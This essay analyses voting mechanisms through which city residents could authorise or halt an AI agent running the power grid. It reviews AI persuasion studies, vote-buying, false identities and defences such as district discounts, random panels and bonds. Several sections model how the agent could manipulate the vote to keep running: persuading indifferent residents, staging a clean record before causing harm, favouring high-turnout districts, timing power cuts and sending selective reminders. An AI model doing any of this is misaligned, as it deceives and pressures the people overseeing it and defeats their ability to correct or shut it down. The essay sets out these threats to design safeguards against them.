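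### How much manipulation a decision can withstand

Let *θ* be the list of what the agent is really worth to each resident, and *θ̃* the list after the agent has influenced them. Chandra and colleagues call a mechanism *δ*-robust if, for every manipulation with

‖*θ̃* − *θ*‖ ≤ *δ*,

the decision is the same as it would have been under *θ*. They prove nothing about this property and do not say how to measure the distance between the two lists.

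Only a rule that always gives the same answer can meet the definition for every *θ*. A series of small shifts can turn a city that loves the agent into one that hates it, and if no small shift changes the decision, the whole series cannot either. A designer can therefore only ask how large a shift it would take to change a particular decision.

In the first quarter's vote, five backers staked 4 each and one objector staked 36, so the agent led by 64 in effective support and needed a lead of 30. If people stake what the agent is worth to them, as the main theorem assumes, the agent still starts if all six valuations move against it by 1.3 each. But if 100 indifferent residents each come to dislike the agent by 0.0006 and stake that much, the opposition's effective support rises from 36 to about 71. The lead falls to about 29, and the agent does not start.

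The square roots cause this, and they equally help an agent that wants to stay on. If the agent persuades the five backers to stake 5 each instead of 4, their effective support rises from 100 to 125. If it instead persuades five lukewarm residents to stake 1 each, the same extra 5 raises support to (10 + 5)² = 225. An agent seeking votes would therefore gain most by persuading people who hardly care.

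People who want to build a streetlight can lobby the neighbours who are deciding whether to pay for it, so this problem does have an analogue in work on public goods. Chandra and colleagues say it has none, because the streetlight itself cannot talk to the neighbours. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* reports interviews with eight volunteers who managed funding rounds at Gitcoin, and six of them complained that quadratic funding favoured the most popular projects. Some projects were better at marketing than at building. One manager replied that heavily promoted projects win only once or twice, because donors notice when nothing gets built. The grid agent differs from these projects mainly because it talks privately with every voter and controls the service they are judging.

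### How well AI persuades people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people in the UK and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

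| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The debaters had picked the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI models' average.

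The AI models won by giving people more information. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

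The fourth experiment comes closest to staking, because it involved money. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI model increased it by 21.3 pence. The model also raised the share of people who gave something by 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did. Under breadth-weighting, that second effect would matter more. If 1,000 of a city's 10,000 households back the agent with equal stakes, adding another 600 households (6% of the city) would raise the money staked by 60% and effective support by 156%.

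When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new donation. But the grid agent could talk to residents before every vote, so it would not have to rely on one conversation.

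The participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes on a conversation with a stranger, which few residents would do for a utility. The AI models also argued about public policy or a charity rather than their own future. The experiments therefore show that an agent could plausibly sway a close vote, but they don't show by how much.

### Software in public consultations

Public bodies already receive comments written by software. Schneier on Security's *AIs and Fake Comments* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers sent 1,000 generated comments to a consultation on Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. Officials accepted them as genuine until the researchers told them otherwise. Older campaigns were easier to spot because their comments repeated the same text. ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a draft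 report to an American federal agency, describes a proceeding in which only about six percent of comments were unique.

When Southern California's air-quality regulator considered phasing out gas-powered appliances in 2025, it received more than 20,000 opposing comments from an AI-powered campaign platform, according to a Los Angeles Times report that Government Technology reprinted. The board dropped the plan, but the comments may not have decided the matter, because almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also took part in the wider campaign. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that energy projects and green regulations now often attract automated comments, and that some agencies are considering ways to screen them out.

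People ran these campaigns, and none involved an agent campaigning for itself. A vote with stakes is also harder to flood than a consultation, because comments are free and anonymous, while stakes cost money and must come from registered residents.

### What each defence stops

| Defence | What it stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Invented residents | Real residents who take payment or are persuaded | Someone has to keep a register |
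| Discounts for coordinated stakes | Blocks of similar backers | Support spread across many groups | Neighbours who agree independently count for less |
| Limits on contact | Persuasion by the agent | Persuasion by the utility | Residents get fewer explanations |
| Randomly drawn panel | Campaigns aimed at known voters | Opinions formed before the draw | Pay and sampling error |
| Minimum-support floor | Approval by a handful of people | Any campaign that adds backers | Apathy can halt a useful agent |
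| Settlement on outcomes | Escaping a penalty by being popular | The vote itself | It needs an honest overseer |

### False identities and paid votes

A person who stakes 36 has effective support of 36. If they split it among nine false identities that stake 4 each, their effective support rises to (9 × 2)² = 324. Splitting a stake equally among *n* identities multiplies its effective support by *n*. Chandra and colleagues assume that someone else has solved this problem. A city is well placed to solve it because every household has an address and an electricity account, but somebody other than the utility should keep the register.

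Checking that every voter is a real person does not ensure that voters act for themselves. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) examines Idena, a blockchain that gave each verified person one account and one vote. Every one to three weeks, all users had to solve puzzles at the same moment, so hardly anyone could maintain several accounts. This kept bots out. But users earned only $2 to $14 each time, and some organisers paid them for control of their accounts. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts, and three controlled about 19%. Two of the three researchers hold Idena's tokens, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure.

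Quadratic funding gives people another reason to collude. If two people each put 5 behind their own project and 5 behind the other's, each project receives (√5 + √5)² = 20, and each person doubles their money. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* finds that larger groups can profit in this way even if some members back out. The gate pays no matching money, so residents cannot do this, and the utility is the one with something to gain.

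Suppose the utility paid 1,000 households $100 each to stake $1 on "run" and covered their stakes. This would cost $101,000, about 1% of the $9 million it earns from an authorised quarter. The households' effective support would be 1,000,000, more than three times that of 100 objectors who stake $30 each. If the terms made the utility forfeit its $20 million bond for buying votes, the bond alone would deter it only if the chance of proof were at least 45%. The chance might be that high, since any of the 1,000 households could reveal the payment. The utility would also risk its future authorisations.

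Keeping individual stakes secret would also help, because a buyer can use public stakes to check that each household staked as agreed. The city could publish only a daily total for each side. But a buyer who controls a household's account could still check its stakes, as Idena's organisers could, and outsiders would find it harder to verify the count.

Buterin and colleagues recommend auditing small groups that give large amounts and imposing penalties much larger than the fraud. They consider collusion a harder problem than fraud, because a rule against coordination may also discourage people from building a community. A residents' meeting and a vote-buying ring can produce the same pattern of stakes. Weyl (2015) was more optimistic in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*. His analysis, which predates software that can talk to every voter, used approximations and found that collusion did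 little harm to quadratic voting in plausible cases.

### Discounts for coordinated stakes

Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, summarise their 2022 paper on how to give less weight to people likely to act together. They argue that identity checks are not enough, because the proof that quadratic funding is efficient fails if ordinary people care even a little about one another. Two earlier methods of discounting failed their test for collusion resistance, and a third could take someone's contribution without adding any funding.

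*Fair Decisions through Plurality* describes the version that Gitcoin adopted. It sorts donors into groups and raises a project's funding only when members of different groups support it. If the groups do not overlap, each group counts as one person who staked the group's total. Suppose the groups are the city's districts. Five backers who stake 4 each count for 100 if they live in five districts, and for 20 if they live in one. Nine false identities that stake 4 each in one district count for 36, so splitting a stake of 36 among them gains nothing.

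Gitcoin's organisers used this method, alone or blended with the old formula, in 32 of 38 rounds after its introduction, and all eight interviewed managers thought it distributed money better. One manager objected that it penalised people who had independently reached the same conclusion. An earlier, stricter version failed because Gitcoin's groups overlapped so much that it reduced every contribution, leaving good and bad projects with nearly equal results. Another version let colluders pass as a diverse crowd by each giving small sums to different projects, though districts are harder to fake than these donation histories.

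For the grid agent, however, the discount could hurt the people who most need a vote. Suppose 20 households in each of five districts stake 1 on "run", and 100 households in the sixth district, which would bear the power cuts, stake 4 each on "halt". Without a discount, "halt" wins by 40,000 to 10,000. With the discount, "run" wins by 500 to 400, because the households facing the power cuts all live in the same district. The city could apply the discount only to stakes on "run", but it would then rely entirely on identity checks to catch false objectors.

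### Keeping the agent away from the vote

The simplest way to protect voters from persuasion by the agent is to leave messaging off the list of tools in its compute licence. The same rule has to cover any other agent that sends customer notices on its behalf. Some residents would miss the quick explanations of why their power went off.

If the agent does need to talk to residents, weaker limits help less. Capping its messages at human length and speed would cut its persuasive effect by about 4 points but still leave it as persuasive as a coached elite debater. A quiet period before the vote would have to be long, because more than 10 of the original 12.9 points would remain after a month if the effect faded at a steady rate. A rule against mentioning the vote is easier to enforce, because software can search every message and a message that breaks the rule is clear proof. The utility could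 still advertise, so the terms should limit that too.

A randomly drawn panel could replace the open vote. If the city draws the members after the quarter ends, nobody can target them in advance. The city could then brief them on the agent's record and bar the agent and the utility from contacting them. Briefing may not protect them much against persuasion, since the AI models' advantage over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0). A random draw also makes vote-buying less effective. A buyer who controlled 40% of accounts, as the largest entities did at Idena, would control a majority of a 100-member panel only about 2% of the time.

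Small panels make mistakes, though. If 55% of residents want the agent, a panel of 50 would fail to give it a majority about 28% of the time, compared with about 1% for a panel of 500. Paying 500 people $200 each for one day a quarter would cost $100,000 a quarter. A panel that votes by simple majority also ignores how strongly people feel. *Bounding Collusion in Capital Allocation DAOs via Subjective Human Oracles*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, uses random selection more narrowly. Randomly assigned inspectors each estimate how much money a project can absorb, and the median becomes a limit the public vote cannot exceed. The city could use a panel in the same way to cap the agent's compute.

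### What a floor and a fine can do

The participation floor doesn't prevent persuasion, because persuasion raises support, and people can use false identities to get past it. A backer whose stake of 40 falls short of the floor of 50 can reach 80 by splitting the money between two identities. A minimum stake would be more useful. If nobody could stake less than 1, the 100 indifferent residents in the earlier example would not have voted over a shift of 0.0006. The minimum has to be low enough for poor households to afford.

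The main protection that Chandra and colleagues propose is to settle the bond on the overseer's finding of harm, not on voters' opinion. An agent that wins over the whole city can still cost the utility 20 million if it does harm. This gives the utility a reason to stop the agent from winning votes it does not deserve, but only if the overseer's findings are credible. If they aren't, only opinion is left to judge the agent by, and manipulating that opinion becomes more valuable.

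A household would get no share of the bond if the agent persuaded it to vote in the agent's favor and then harmed it. This is another reason to compensate everyone harmed, however they voted.

### A good record can be staged

Residents should consider how the agent has behaved. Chandra and colleagues call past behaviour one of the strongest signals residents have, but an agent that wants more authority later has a strong incentive to behave well now.

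Suppose a resident thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent is careful, with a 5% chance of a harm finding each quarter, and a 20% chance that it is careless, with a 9% chance of a finding each quarter. After three years without a finding, she should raise her estimate that the agent is careful to 87%. Now suppose the 20% is instead the chance that the agent is staging good behaviour and is, for the time being, just as careful. Three years without a finding are then equally likely either way, so her estimate should stay at 80%.

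Residents benefit from staged good behaviour while it lasts. But a long clean record could win the agent more support, which releases more compute and lets it do more damage when it stops pretending. The city can limit this risk by keeping the safety ceiling, the bond and the audit rate the same however good the record looks. It can also publish separate results for situations the agent could not have prepared for, such as quarters chosen for audit after they ended.

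The agent also controls something that residents value, so it could spare districts with many voters or move unpopular cuts from the week before the deadline to the week after. Secret stakes would make it harder to favor those districts, although the agent might still guess which they are from past turnout. The overseer could detect delayed cuts by comparing the weeks on either side of each deadline with the rest of the quarter.

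### When few people vote

The vote can go wrong even if nobody manipulates it. Suppose 500 households would each stake 1 on "run" and 250 would each stake 5 on "halt". If everyone votes, "halt" wins 312,500 to 250,000. If 60% of the agent's supporters vote and only 40% of its opponents do, "run" wins 90,000 to 50,000. Opponents might vote less because they work longer hours, have moved recently or have given up on the overseer.

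Turnout can also fall on the other side. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) gives the example of a nearly indifferent voter who does not vote because they know that someone else feels strongly and that changing the result would cost too much. In the grid vote, this would reduce the weight of the many households with little to gain and partly offset the bias towards large numbers. But nobody could know in advance which effect would be larger.

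The main theorem assumes that everyone is willing to stake, so it does not address low turnout. Halving turnout cuts effective support to a quarter, so a minimum that suits a busy vote may be impossible to reach in a quiet one. Chandra and colleagues accept that low or unrepresentative turnout weakens their guarantees and that designers have to plan for it.

One correction is to divide each group's effective support by the square of its turnout. In the example, this restores 250,000 and 312,500 exactly. It works only if the city can tell which group each household belongs to, perhaps by district, and if voters resemble non-voters. It also makes each vote in a low-turnout district count for more, so a campaign would concentrate there.

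Standing stakes would raise turnout, but because they renew automatically, they would also keep counting after a household had been persuaded and then changed its mind back. If a household staked on "run" after a convincing conversation, the stake would still count ten months later, when most of the conversation's effect had worn off. The city could make standing stakes expire after a year.

The agent can also influence the vote through turnout, which the definition of robustness does not cover. Suppose it sends a reminder of the deadline only to households whose bills went down. The reminder contains nothing false and changes nobody's valuation, so the distance between *θ̃* and *θ* is zero, yet it could reverse the decision. The city, rather than the agent, should therefore send every household the same reminder on the same day.
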